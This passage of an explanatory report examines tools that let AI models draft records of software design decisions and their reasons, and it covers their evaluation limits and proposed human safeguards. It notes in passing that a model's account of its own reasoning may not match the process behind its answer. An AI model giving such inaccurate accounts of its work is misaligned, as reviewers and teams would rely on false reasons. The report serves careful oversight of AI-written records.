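The second column of scores matters more, because a successor needs to know that the model chose MD5, not just that it made some choice about security. GPT-4o's results are probably too high, since it also wrote the reference answers. Two developers checked the answers for 30 of the tasks and agreed that 110 of 111 assumptions were valid. All the models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably do better. The test contains only five security assumptions, far too few to show how well the method works where mistakes are most serious.

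AssumptionMiner lists alternatives that the model could have chosen, whether or not the model considered them, so they are not necessarily rejected options. A log entry that reads "alternative: bcrypt" would help a developer improve the code, because bcrypt is a safer way to store passwords than MD5. But the entry would not show that anyone had compared the two, so an auditor would be wrong to treat it as evidence of careful design.

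### Whether a machine's reason is the team's reason

A draft can be clear and plausible but wrong about why the team made its choice, because GADR can recover only what people said while somebody was recording. If the chatbot's managers had already dropped the filter in January to save time, even a perfect summary of a March meeting about the filter's cost would give cost as the reason.

AssumptionMiner infers the model's reasons from even less evidence. Its records include a field for why the model made each choice, but the prompt that fills the field contains only the original request and the finished code. Wu tested whether the system finds choices, links them to the right lines of code and supports revisions, but not whether the stated reasons are correct. Reasons an agent records while it works, as Lore proposes, are better evidence because it writes them before anybody knows how the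 design turned out. Even so, a model's account of its reasoning may not match the process that produced its answer.

Asking the team to approve the draft is a weak safeguard, because people who read a sensible reason may come to believe it was theirs. It is better to ask each person who made the decision to write one sentence giving the main reason before they see the draft. With three people, that might take 15 minutes in total. If two write "cost" and one writes "the release date", the record should include both reasons and say that they disagreed. The draft should also quote the part of the transcript that supports each reason, so that a reviewer can spot any reason that nobody gave.

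That is too much work for hundreds of small coding choices, so a team can let a model draft those records and label them "drafted by a model, not confirmed". The people who rejected the filter should write the reasons themselves and let the model fill in the dates, links and formatting. Another reason for this is "cognitive debt", a concern among members of the focus group. The term means the loss of understanding that builds up when people accept an AI system's work without thinking it through. If a model wrote the reasons, the team would also miss the disagreements that drafting brings out.
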